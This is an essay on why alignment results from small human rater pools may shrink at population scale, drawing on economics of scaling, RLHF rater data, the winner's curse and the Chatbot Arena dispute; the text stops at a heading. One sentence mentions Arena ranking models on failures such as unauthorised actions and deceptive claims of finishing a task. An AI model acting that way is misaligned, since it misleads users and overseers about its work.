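# Why alignment results validated on small rater pools may degrade at population scale

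## Pilots, populations and how alignment results are validated

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers, its users or other people affected by it want. For chatbots and other products based on large language models, much of the evidence that this work has succeeded comes from human judgement. Raters compare a model's responses and mark the better one, and testers try to provoke bad ones. The raters and testers number from a few dozen to a few thousand, but hundreds of millions of people may use the model after release.

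Economists have studied what happens when a social programme expands from a small trial to a large population. A city might try a preschool programme on a hundred children and find a large benefit, but the benefit often shrinks when the programme expands. The small trial is a pilot, the target population is everyone the expanded programme will reach, and the loss of benefit between the two is a voltage drop. Researchers can check alignment results for the causes of voltage drops that economists have found, though a voltage drop in a social programme does not by itself prove that an alignment result will degrade.

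### How raters' choices become a model's behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people rank several responses to the same prompt. Second, where more than one person judged the same response, the developer combines their rankings. Third, a second model, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any response. Fourth, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The raters take no part in this last step, and the language model trains against a prediction of what they would have preferred.

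OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. The contractors first wrote model answers, which the researchers used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model trained on rankings for some 33,000 prompts. It learned a score *r* for each response *y* to a prompt *x* such that

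$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The reward model predicts even odds between two responses with equal scores, and about a 73 percent chance that a rater will pick the first if it leads by one point. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 such pairs, but these are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to feed in all the pairs from one prompt as a unit. The number of comparisons can therefore greatly overstate how much evidence a developer has.

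The contractors also did most of the final judging. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Those prompts came from OpenAI's trial interface, not from finished products, and the dataset was over 96 percent English. Contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of 40 people. They hired a second set of raters, who had produced no training data, and found that these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6 percent.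 These results are good evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of its original raters. They are weaker evidence about users at large, because the second set of raters came from the same two vendors and the left-out groups had all passed the same screening. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

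The people who rate outputs for today's leading models are harder to count than the 40 contractors of 2022. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors. A contract of about half a million dollars is considered small, and a typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent public source of human preferences released for models. As of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Many teams also use AI models for part of the rating, and the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

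Red teaming provides another kind of evidence. Testers try to make the model produce harmful output before the public does, and the developer uses what they find to fix the model. If they find nothing, that result again reflects a limited number of people trying a limited number of things.

### What economists mean by a voltage drop

The phrase comes from implementation science, the study of how to bring tested treatments into routine practice, as Collins (2023), in *John List’s The Voltage Effect*, notes in reviewing the book that took it up for economics. The book's author, an economist at the University of Chicago, worked out a theory of scaling with Omar Al-Ubaydli, Dana Suskind and others. List (2026), in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, defines the size of the drop as

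$$v = 1 - \frac{(B/C)_{\text{scale}}}{(B/C)_{\text{pilot}}}$$

where *B/C* is benefit divided by cost. A programme that returns eight dollars per dollar in the pilot and two at scale has lost 75 percent. List's leading example is Perry Preschool, a small American trial whose benefits came to roughly seven to ten times its cost. It inspired Head Start, which serves nearly a million children a year, and whose modest cognitive gains largely faded by third grade.

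In a 2024 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Al-Ubaydli and List trace such losses to five causes. One is that the original result may be a false positive. A study in Honolulu found that D.A.R.E., a school programme against drug use, was effective, with a reported 2 percent chance of a statistical fluke, but later studies of the expanded programme found that it did not work. The people may also differ, as when early adopters of an energy-saving scheme care more about saving energy than everyone else does. The situation may differ too. A smart thermostat was expected to produce large savings at its best settings, but they did not appear at scale because most customers undid those settings.

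The fourth cause is spillovers. Uber gave a small group of riders in Seattle a five-dollar coupon, and their extra trips more than paid for it. When it gave the coupon to a larger group, there were too few drivers, fares and waiting times rose, and demand fell overall. The last cause is supply. On Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, List said that an experimental preschool in Chicago Heights needed 30 teachers and could hire them as any local school would. A version for the whole region might need 30,000, and that many teachers of the same quality could not be found on the same budget.

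The list is a way of sorting cases, and its scientific support is modest. Collins agrees with most of it but objects that List, who is known for running experiments, draws these five causes from experience. The entries also change from one work to the next. The formal model in the 2026 paper has terms for the quality of implementation, the mix of participants, cost, attendance and market-wide effects, but none for false positives. Losses can compound in that model, and the same is true in alignment. Because early skills feed later ones, a 30 percent fall in the quality of teaching makes the pilot overstate the benefit by a factor of about 1.8 (List prints 2.1, but the formula yields 1.8). Raters' judgements likewise pass through a reward model before they reach the language model, so an error at the first stage can grow at the second.

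List also distinguishes external validity from scaling, which policy debates often conflate. External validity concerns whether an effect holds for other people and places. Scaling concerns whether the balance of benefits and costs holds when a programme goes from a pilot to a whole population. Opening a copy of the preschool in Atlanta would test external validity, while opening a thousand copies around Chicago would test scaling, because the thousand copies would compete for the same teachers. Similarly, a model has a problem of external validity if it pleases raters in Ohio but disappoints users in Kenya, and a problem of scale if it works well for each user alone but changes schools or job markets once everybody has it.

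### Where the 50 to 90 percent figure comes from

The claim that 50 to 90 percent of results "lose voltage", or shrink at scale, deserves little weight, though writers on scaling often repeat it. List's 2026 paper uses the range both for the share of results that shrink and for how much they shrink. In a passage of *The Voltage Effect* quoted in Bright's (2022) review, List credits the figure to Straight Talk on Evidence, a project that reviews evaluations of social programmes.

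A report by Straight Talk on Evidence contains figures in that range, but most of them measure how often ideas fail a rigorous test, not how often proven ideas fail at scale. About 80 to 90 percent of 13,000 randomised trials at Google and Microsoft reportedly found no significant effect. Close to 90 percent of 90 educational interventions showed weak or no effects in trials that a federal institute commissioned, as did about 75 percent of job-training programmes tested for the US Department of Labor. Only the medical figure compares early results with later ones, with more definitive trials overturning 50 to 80 percent of initial positive findings. Even that comparison mostly concerns better testing, because the later results also came from trials rather than from wider use.

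The figure is still gaining authority. *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy 'voltage drops'*, a policy brief from the Australian National University, where List also holds a post, presents it as new evidence from the university but gives no data. A Center for Global Development discussion of List's work is more careful. It calls "Nothing scales!" an overstatement because many interventions have had positive effects at scale, though it grants that there are also many failures. Economics therefore offers no general failure rate that can be applied to chatbots. The individual causes of failure at scale are more useful, since researchers can look for each of them separately.

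### Testing under the constraints of scale

List's remedy is called Option C thinking. An ordinary A/B test compares the programme at its best with no programme. As VoxDev describes it, the simplest form of Option C adds a version that could run at scale. At Chicago Heights, this meant recruiting teachers of varying ability to test whether the curriculum worked without exceptional staff.

The 2026 paper sets out three stages. The designers first test the programme with average staff, representative participants and realistic costs. Next they use the results to work out who gains enough to justify the expense, and aim the programme at those people. If quality is the weak point, they spend money on training and support before they expand. This approach makes the first experiment more expensive, and the approach's inventors warn in Issues in Science and Technology that expensive trials favour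 famous professors at elite institutions.

For an alignment team, the same thinking would mean running part of the evaluation with unscreened raters, on ordinary users' conversations, inside the products that other companies will build. The InstructGPT study took a small step in this direction by having unscreened raters judge the model, but it kept the same prompts and rating task.

### The gap as a sum of five parts

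It helps to write down what can differ between a pilot and wide use. Let *B*(*p*, *c*, *i*, *s*) be the true average benefit of a model for people *p*, under conditions *c*, with implementers *i* (those who carry out the rating and the deployment), when a share *s* of the population uses it. Let 0 mark the pilot's value of each, and 1 the value at scale. The pilot does not observe *B* directly; it produces an estimate, $\hat{B}$. The gap between the estimate and the result at scale is then

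$$\hat{B} - B(p_1,c_1,i_1,s_1) = E + P + C + I + G$$

| Part | Difference it measures | How it could arise in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, sampling and selection error | $\hat{B} - B(p_0,c_0,i_0,s_0)$ | Few raters, and a developer who releases the best-scoring of many candidate models |
| *P*, people | $B(p_0,c_0,i_0,s_0) - B(p_1,c_0,i_0,s_0)$ | Screened English-speaking raters in place of the public |
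| *C*, conditions | $B(p_1,c_0,i_0,s_0) - B(p_1,c_1,i_0,s_0)$ | One comparison under written instructions in place of a long private conversation |
| *I*, implementers | $B(p_1,c_1,i_0,s_0) - B(p_1,c_1,i_1,s_0)$ | A small team in touch with the researchers in place of large vendors, AI judges and outside companies |
| *G*, general-equilibrium effects | $B(p_1,c_1,i_1,s_0) - B(p_1,c_1,i_1,s_1)$ | Changes in behaviour, prices or competition once nearly everyone uses such models |

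The equation is true by construction, because each term starts where the previous one ends. It can't be used to predict anything until someone measures the terms. Economists have measured several of them. To study selection, they compared academic nudge trials with those of government nudge units. They used the Opower energy trials to study people and places, a teacher trial in Kenya to study implementers, and a job-placement trial in France to study general-equilibrium effects. The sum counts only benefits, whereas List's ratio also falls when costs rise.

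The effects of changing the raters and changing the conditions interact, so the loss attributed to each depends on which is changed first. In an invented example, a new model beats the old one by 20 points with pilot raters under pilot conditions, by 15 with the public under pilot conditions, by 16 with pilot raters in ordinary use, and by 6 with the public in ordinary use. The total loss is 14 points. If the raters change first, 5 points are attributed to raters and 9 to conditions. If the conditions change first, 4 are attributed to conditions and 10 to raters. A test that varies each factor while holding the other at its pilot value would find losses of 5 and 4 points, and would miss more than a third of the total.

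Any part can also be negative, meaning that the pilot understated the benefit. Spillovers can help, for example, when users teach one another how to get better answers. Carefully selected raters do not always agree with one another more, either. The unscreened second set of InstructGPT raters agreed 77.3 percent of the time, more often than the screened contractors did.

One question outside the sum is whether an average is the right summary. All five parts could be zero, and the average benefit could be the same in the pilot and the population, while in both the model helped nine people in ten a little and served the tenth badly. Coyne makes a related point about design, that a developer who recruits varied raters to catch varied harms works against that purpose by averaging their answers.

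The other question is whether approval is the right thing to measure. As Lambert observes, a rater's choice shows only that the rater preferred one response to the alternatives shown, and all of them may have been wrong. The InstructGPT raters had not written the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what each prompt's writer wanted. They also marked whether an output was potentially harmful, until the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

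The right quantity depends partly on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or the community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's process for InstructGPT fits the first role, since it treated 75 percent agreement with the researchers as a soft threshold for hiring raters. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne classes this as the second role, supplying evidence.

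### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting alignment results to degrade has four premises:

1. The result is an estimate from few people, prompts and operators.
2. The developer did not draw these at random from the target population.
3. The result depends on the features in which they differ from that population.
4. Nothing corrects the difference before it does harm.

The conclusion is that results will change at scale, usually for the worse.

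The first premise is hard to dispute for the documented cases, and the second is nearly as secure, given how developers recruit raters. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that annotators' judgements stand in for "human preferences", while end users range from students wanting homework help to people seeking mental health support. One reply is that an unrepresentative pool is no defect if raters exist to extend the designers' judgement, and Coyne accepts that complaints about representativeness are misplaced on this model. Although this reply settles whose preferences the developer meant to capture, it leaves open whether the public gets the benefit found in the pilot.

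Most of the disagreement should be about the third premise, which probably holds for some behaviours and not others. Whether a sum is correct, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter *g*, does not depend on who checks it, and developers can build preference data for such behaviours automatically. Tone, political balance and the right response to someone in distress plausibly depend on who is asking and who is judging. The drop from 72.4 to 69.6 percent in the InstructGPT data shows a slight dependence even among contractors who had passed the same test.

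One objection to the fourth premise is that developers keep collecting data after release. Lambert describes thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side comparisons inside everyday products, and companies can retrain a model on this feedback. List told Big Brains that governments find it much harder to withdraw a programme, because interest groups form around it. But user feedback arrives only after people have encountered a problem, and it covers only the problems they notice and dislike.

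Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the result will change, not that it will usually change for the worse. The economics literature offers selection as a reason to expect a decline. Researchers tend to test an idea with people and in situations where it is likely to work, and funders expand the ideas that did well. An AI developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one that raters liked best is in a similar position. How much of the expected loss is real depends heavily on how strong this selection is.

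## Sampling error and the selection of winning results

Some voltage drops are illusory because the benefit was never as large as the pilot reported. When a better measurement later gives a lower estimate, the programme seems to have lost some of its effect as it scaled. This illusory drop is *E* in the five-part sum. Small samples make estimates noisy, but noise alone would make them too low about as often as too high. The reported estimates tend to be too high when someone selects the results that look good.

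### Nudges in journals and in government

Some of the best evidence on this comes from nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, without banning any option or significantly changing financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from two of the largest nudge units in the United States. These units are teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing, such as getting vaccinated or joining a savings plan, by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge-unit trials.

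The trials also differed in size. In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report a median treatment group of 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the nudge-unit trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a nudge's effect, a typical journal trial needed the true effect to be at least 6.3 percentage points, while a typical nudge-unit trial needed only 0.8 points.

Small trials and selective publication can together inflate published estimates. A trial that can detect 6.3 points has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its estimate) of about 2.25 points. By the usual convention, its result is statistically significant only if the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points. Suppose the true effect is 1.4 points. About 9 percent of such trials would reach significance by luck, and their estimates would average 5.5 points, nearly four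 times the true effect. In a typical nudge-unit trial, an estimate of 0.6 points is significant. With the same true effect, nearly all such trials would reach significance, and their estimates would average close to 1.4 points.

The journal data show signs of such a filter. Nine papers had a best result just above the threshold for significance and only two had one just below it, while the nudge units' results showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a paper with no significant results was a tenth as likely to be published as a paper with at least one. Correcting for this reduces the journal average from 8.7 points to 3.2. In the final version, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. Journal trials more often used face-to-face contact, where the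 nudge units sent letters and emails. In the working paper, they had written that selection could account for the whole gap. The share therefore depends on the statistical model, and there are only 26 journal trials to fit one to.

Sixteen of the nudge-unit trials also became academic papers, and significant results are over-represented among those too. Yet their average effect was 1.0 points, no higher than the full set's. The trials were so large that chance had little effect on their results, so selecting the significant ones did little to inflate the average. An AI developer who can't avoid choosing among results can still limit this inflation by making each test more precise.

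*Scaling Nudges* offers another explanation, based on 123 nudge trials and two large experiments on COVID-19 vaccination. Nudges tended to work less well on people who were unlikely to act anyway, and measured effects were smaller when the outcome also counted people who had only switched from one option to another. Those would be real differences in people and measurement. This explanation is consistent with the baseline rates in DellaVigna and Linos's data. Without a nudge, 26 percent of people in the journal trials did the desired thing, compared with 17 percent in the nudge units' trials. The two explanations are compatible, and the nudge units did not repeat the journal trials, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much smaller any single nudge's effect became.

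### How much 40,000 comparisons are worth

Sample size is easy to count in a nudge trial because each person contributes one outcome. A rater may contribute a thousand judgments, but they aren't independent, since someone who likes long answers will repeatedly favour the more long-winded model.

Suppose raters make *n* comparisons between a new model and an old one, with *m* comparisons each. Score each comparison 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses, and let σ² be the variance of that score. Let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same rater, and assume that different raters are independent. Each comparison then shares a rater with *m* − 1 others, so the variance of the average is

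$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

With independent comparisons it would be σ²/*n*. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent comparisons that would give the same precision, is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose 40 raters, about as many as InstructGPT had, make 1,000 comparisons each, and the correlation ρ between comparisons by the same rater is 0.05. This is a mild difference in taste. If the average rater picks the new model half the time, roughly two thirds of raters pick it between 39 and 61 percent of the time. The 40,000 comparisons then give only as much precision as 40,000/50.95, or about 785, independent ones. The standard error of a 50 percent win rate is 1.8 points, not the 0.25 points found by treating all 40,000 as independent. More comparisons from the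 same raters would barely reduce this error, because the effective sample size can never exceed 40/0.05, or 800.

If 4,000 raters make ten comparisons each, the total is the same but the effective sample size is about 27,600. The value of ρ is an assumption and will vary with the task, so the table also includes two other values.

| Rater pool | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 raters, 1,000 comparisons each | 3,640 (0.8 points) | 785 (1.8 points) | 199 (3.5 points) |
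| 4,000 raters, 10 comparisons each | 36,700 (0.3 points) | 27,600 (0.3 points) | 14,300 (0.4 points) |

*Effective sample size, with the standard error of a 50 percent win rate in brackets.*

Sampling error matters little when the result is very large. InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate over GPT-3 is many standard errors from 50 percent on any line of the table. But a new version that wins 52 percent of comparisons against the current one may be no better if only 40 people judged them, and developers often have to choose between versions about that close.

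Prompts are a sample too. A model may win on a particular prompt because of something odd about it, and then most raters who see that prompt will agree. With *R* raters, *Q* prompts and a separate correlation for each, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\rho_R}{R} + \frac{\rho_Q}{Q} + \frac{1-\rho_R-\rho_Q}{n}}$$

If the 40,000 comparisons cover 1,000 prompts and the correlation within a prompt is 0.10, the standard error for the pool of 4,000 raters rises from 0.3 points to nearly 0.6. Recruiting 40,000 people to make one comparison each would barely reduce it, because most of the error now comes from using only 1,000 prompts.

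A raw count of prompts can mislead, as a count of comparisons can. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Removing duplicates shrank the set by about 20 percent on average. The mix of prompts also changed, with Russian prompts growing from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024, so even a large sample from one period can be unrepresentative of the next.

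The model's answers also add random variation, since many models respond differently each time to the same prompt. Homan, Korn and colleagues note in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that estimates of a model's reliability are usually based on at most a few responses per prompt.

### More items or more raters

A developer with a fixed budget of 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 conversations, or 20 ratings for each of 50. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology compared such designs by simulation in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). They fitted statistical distributions to five sets of human labels and generated artificial ratings from those distributions. They also generated answers from two artificial models, one with more error than the other, so they knew in advance which was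 better. They then tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 raters per item, and checked which designs could detect the difference.

The answer depended mainly on how they scored the models. One score was accuracy, the share of items on which a model's label matches the majority vote. Another was total variation, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the raters'. The table shows the smallest budget that detected the difference in each dataset, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

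| Dataset | Items | Accuracy: raters per item (budget) | Total variation: raters per item (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 1 (2,500) | 120 (1,000) |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations, rated for safety | 1 (1,000) | 80 (500) |
| D3code | 4,554 items, rated for offensiveness in 21 countries | 2 (2,500) | 140 (1,000) |
| JobsQ1 | 2,000 job-related tweets, labelled for point of view | 1 (250) | 40 (250) |
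| JobsQ3 | The same tweets, labelled for job changes | 100 (500) | 240 (250) |

When only the majority vote matters, it is usually better to rate more comments than to collect more ratings per comment. With 2,500 ratings drawn from the Toxicity distribution, the better model scored higher on accuracy in 86 percent of runs when each comment had one rating. This fell to 65 percent with ten ratings on each of 250 comments, and to 41 percent with 100 ratings on each of 25 comments. Extra raters make the majority label more stable, but they also raise the weaker model's accuracy, which narrows the gap between the models, and they leave fewer comments to test on.

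The number of ratings per item matters when the developer wants to measure disagreement. If 55 percent of people call one conversation unsafe and 95 percent call another unsafe, both have the same majority label, and a single rating of each can't show the difference. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. It also says that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer distributes them well.

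That advice is based on which designs gave statistically significant differences. When Pandita and colleagues looked instead for the narrowest confidence intervals on total variation, the best designs had between one and eight raters per item. They also did not test the advice on newly collected data because, they say, collecting it was beyond their budget. The larger problem for preference data is that the simulator draws every rating independently, so it treats a thousand ratings from 20 people the same as a thousand from different people. If 20 people each rate the same 50 conversations and ρ is 0.05, their thousand ratings carry about as much information as 290 independent ones, so a budget of 1,000 is better read as a minimum.

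### The winner's curse

When a developer releases the highest-scoring of many versions, that version's score will on average overstate its quality, even if every test was fair, because luck is likely to have raised the top score. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose a developer has 20 new versions, all as good as the current model, and tests each on its own panel of 40 raters under the assumptions above. Each version's true win rate is 50 percent, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will appear to beat the current model 53.3 percent of the time. With panels of 4,000 raters, the overstatement falls from 3.3 points to about 0.6.

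In practice, some versions really are better. If true quality varies across versions with standard deviation τ, and the test has standard error *s*, the part of the winner's lead over the average version that one should expect to be real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

when both follow bell curves. If τ is also 1.8 points, the best of 20 versions will score about 4.8 points above the average version, and only 2.4 points of that will survive a new test. Releasing the top scorer is still the right decision, but users will get about half the advertised improvement. Harm tests have the same problem in reverse. A developer who picks the version with the lowest measured harm rate will tend to understate how often it does harm.

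### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the best-known case of this problem in AI. It turns visitors' votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time. Companies could test unreleased variants there under false names and publish only the score of the one they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. The conference version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, adds that the provider with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

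Singh and colleagues tested how much this could help by entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which employs several of them and competes on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain, but they report conflicting figures: about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary, and about 50 points for 20 in the body of the paper.

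LMArena, which operates the site, rejected those numbers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to raising a win rate from 50 percent to 51.6 percent. LMArena also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

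A rough calculation supports the operators' claim about the size of the effect. With 3,000 independent votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The operators' point about overlapping intervals is a weaker reply. Chance would be expected to produce a 17-point gap between identical models, but a company that may keep the higher score still benefits from it.

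The two sides were also partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, separates real differences between variants from luck in the voting, and argues that a benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is correct, and it explains how one side could arrive at 11 points and the other at 50 or more. But a company with 27 attempts still has an advantage over an equally good rival with one, and the variant that Arena's voters like best may not be the one that serves other users best.

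The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on September 17, 2025, it began filtering out voters with statistically anomalous patterns. A day later, it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that had been tested anonymously. The label stays until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena also now shows the range of ranks that a model's confidence interval allows, so readers can see when two models are effectively tied.

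Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. A score needs at least 1,000 votes to count as stable. At that minimum, by the same rough calculation, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high until new votes came in. In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from a new source with longer and harder prompts, and corrected for two biases it found there, one of which favoured the answer on the left. Since October it has also ranked models on alignment, based on failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. Companies that used those scores to choose among variants would understate their models' failures in the same way.

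### What pre-registration and fresh raters can repair

Pre-registration means writing down before a test what it will measure, on whom, and how the researchers will analyse the results. For a model release, the plan could state how many versions the developer will compare, on which prompts, with how many raters, and when the test will stop. The main benefit comes from publishing every result afterwards. A reader who knows that a 53.3 percent win rate was the best of 20, with a standard error of 1.8 points, can see that it may be due to chance.

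Because the nudge units logged every trial whatever its result, DellaVigna and Linos could compare the published trials with all the others. As far as they could tell, none of the journal papers was pre-registered. Singh and colleagues similarly asked Chatbot Arena to publish every private score, with no right to retract, and to set a public limit on the number of variants tested at a time, for example three. Arena's current policy includes neither the publication rule nor a fixed limit. But even a complete record doesn't make small tests less noisy, and a developer who follows a plan can still choose the luckiest of 20 versions.

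A developer can correct for that luck by picking a winner with one panel, measuring it again with people who had no part in the choice, and reporting only the second result. In the example of 20 equal versions, the winner would average 50 percent with the second panel. Pooling old and new votes reduces the overstatement more slowly. If 3,000 old votes overstate the result by 11 points, adding 3,000 new ones still leaves an overstatement of 5.5 points.

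The second panel has to be larger than 40 raters, since another panel of that size would have the same standard error of 1.8 points. The developer also has to accept a disappointing result, because trying more versions until one passes would start the selection again. The new raters should also see new prompts, or a version that won because the old prompts happened to suit it will win again.

New raters from the same pool can't reveal that a model has adapted to that pool's tastes. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. On a test built from Arena prompts, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training mix. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena rightly objects that an AI judge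 decided the wins on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the experiment does not measure the effect on human votes. If human votes respond similarly, new Arena visitors would confirm the gain, because people like them really would prefer the model's answers.

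## Which people and places the results come from

When a result depends on where the raters came from, the error falls mainly under *P* in the five-part sum. One source of this error is site selection bias, which occurs when the places that adopt or test a programme are those where its effect is unusually large or small. If the towns that volunteer for a trial are those where the programme works best, the trial will overstate the benefit elsewhere, even if the researchers make no mistakes.

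More data from the same source reduces sampling error but does not reduce site selection bias. Suppose 70 percent of a model's users like its cautious manner and 30 percent dislike it. If a screening test for raters passes 90 percent of those who like it and 20 percent of those who don't, about 91 percent of the hired raters will like it. A panel of 40 might report 85 or 97 percent by chance. A panel of 40,000 would report almost exactly 91 percent, which is 21 points above the true share among users.

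### The Opower trials

Trials of letters from Opower, an energy software company, measure this bias unusually well. The two-page letters compared a household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had tested them in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used data from the first ten trials to forecast the savings in the other 101.

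The letters cut electricity use by 1.67 percent at the first ten sites and by 1.26 percent at the later ones, after an adjustment for how often the letters went out. If costs per household stayed the same, savings per dollar fell by about a quarter. Sampling error can't explain the drop, because the first ten trials included about 508,000 households and the better of Allcott's two forecasts for the later sites, 1.66 percent, was too high by nearly seven times its standard error. In a national programme, the two forecasts would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million and $920 million.

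Part of the decline happened within utilities. They often began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and added other customers later. Each new group saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before, or 0.06 points less once Allcott accounted for how much electricity the groups used.

The utilities that joined early also differed from those that joined later. Utilities were more likely to sign up if they served richer and more environmentally minded areas, where residents also responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit, investor-owned utilities waited until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers saved about half a percentage point less than customers of cooperatives and other non-profits, perhaps because they paid less attention to mail from the company. Large utilities, by contrast, were more likely to join even though their customers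 seem to have responded slightly less, possibly because city residents are less likely to know the neighbours in the comparison.

Starting with heavy users was deliberate, but most of the early selection between utilities was not. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, starting with people they knew, and neither they nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best. An AI developer who hires whichever contractors are easiest to reach can likewise get a biased pool without anyone trying to make the model look good.

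Adding more sites corrected the error slowly. Even the full set of 111 trials was unrepresentative of the country. Applying their average effect to all large American utilities gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion, while adjusting for the utilities' characteristics gives $1.45 billion. Choosing sites at random would have corrected the error much faster. The effects had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across sites, so the average of ten random sites would typically have differed from the average of all 111 by about 0.14 points, compared with 0.36 points for the first ten sites.

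### Why detailed household data did not fix the forecast

The natural remedy is to adjust for differences between the early and later customers. Allcott had data on twelve characteristics, including income, education, the age of the house and whether the household rented. Only four clearly predicted how much a household would save: its electricity use compared with its neighbours', electric heating, a swimming pool and floor area.

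Adjusting for these four characteristics with a regression made one forecast worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 28 percent of homes at the later sites, compared with 12 percent at the first ten. The regression therefore predicted that savings would rise to 1.92 percent, but they fell. The other forecast gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones, which left the estimate almost unchanged at 1.66 percent. Across the 101 later sites, the savings predicted by the regression were not positively correlated with actual savings.

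Household data missed factors that are the same for everyone at a site, such as who owns the utility. A characteristic can also relate to savings differently among neighbourhoods than among utilities. For example, neighbourhoods with more Democratic voters often saved less in the household data, but utilities in more Democratic areas tended to have larger effects. The utility characteristics that Allcott added to the analysis explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites, and most of the rest remained unexplained.

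Opower is only one programme, and personal data may predict responses better in others. In AI evaluation, a developer might record each rater's age, sex and education, find that they have little effect on the ratings, and wrongly conclude that the results will hold for the wider population. The raters may still differ from that population in something they all share, such as having signed up with the same vendor.

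### How developers select raters

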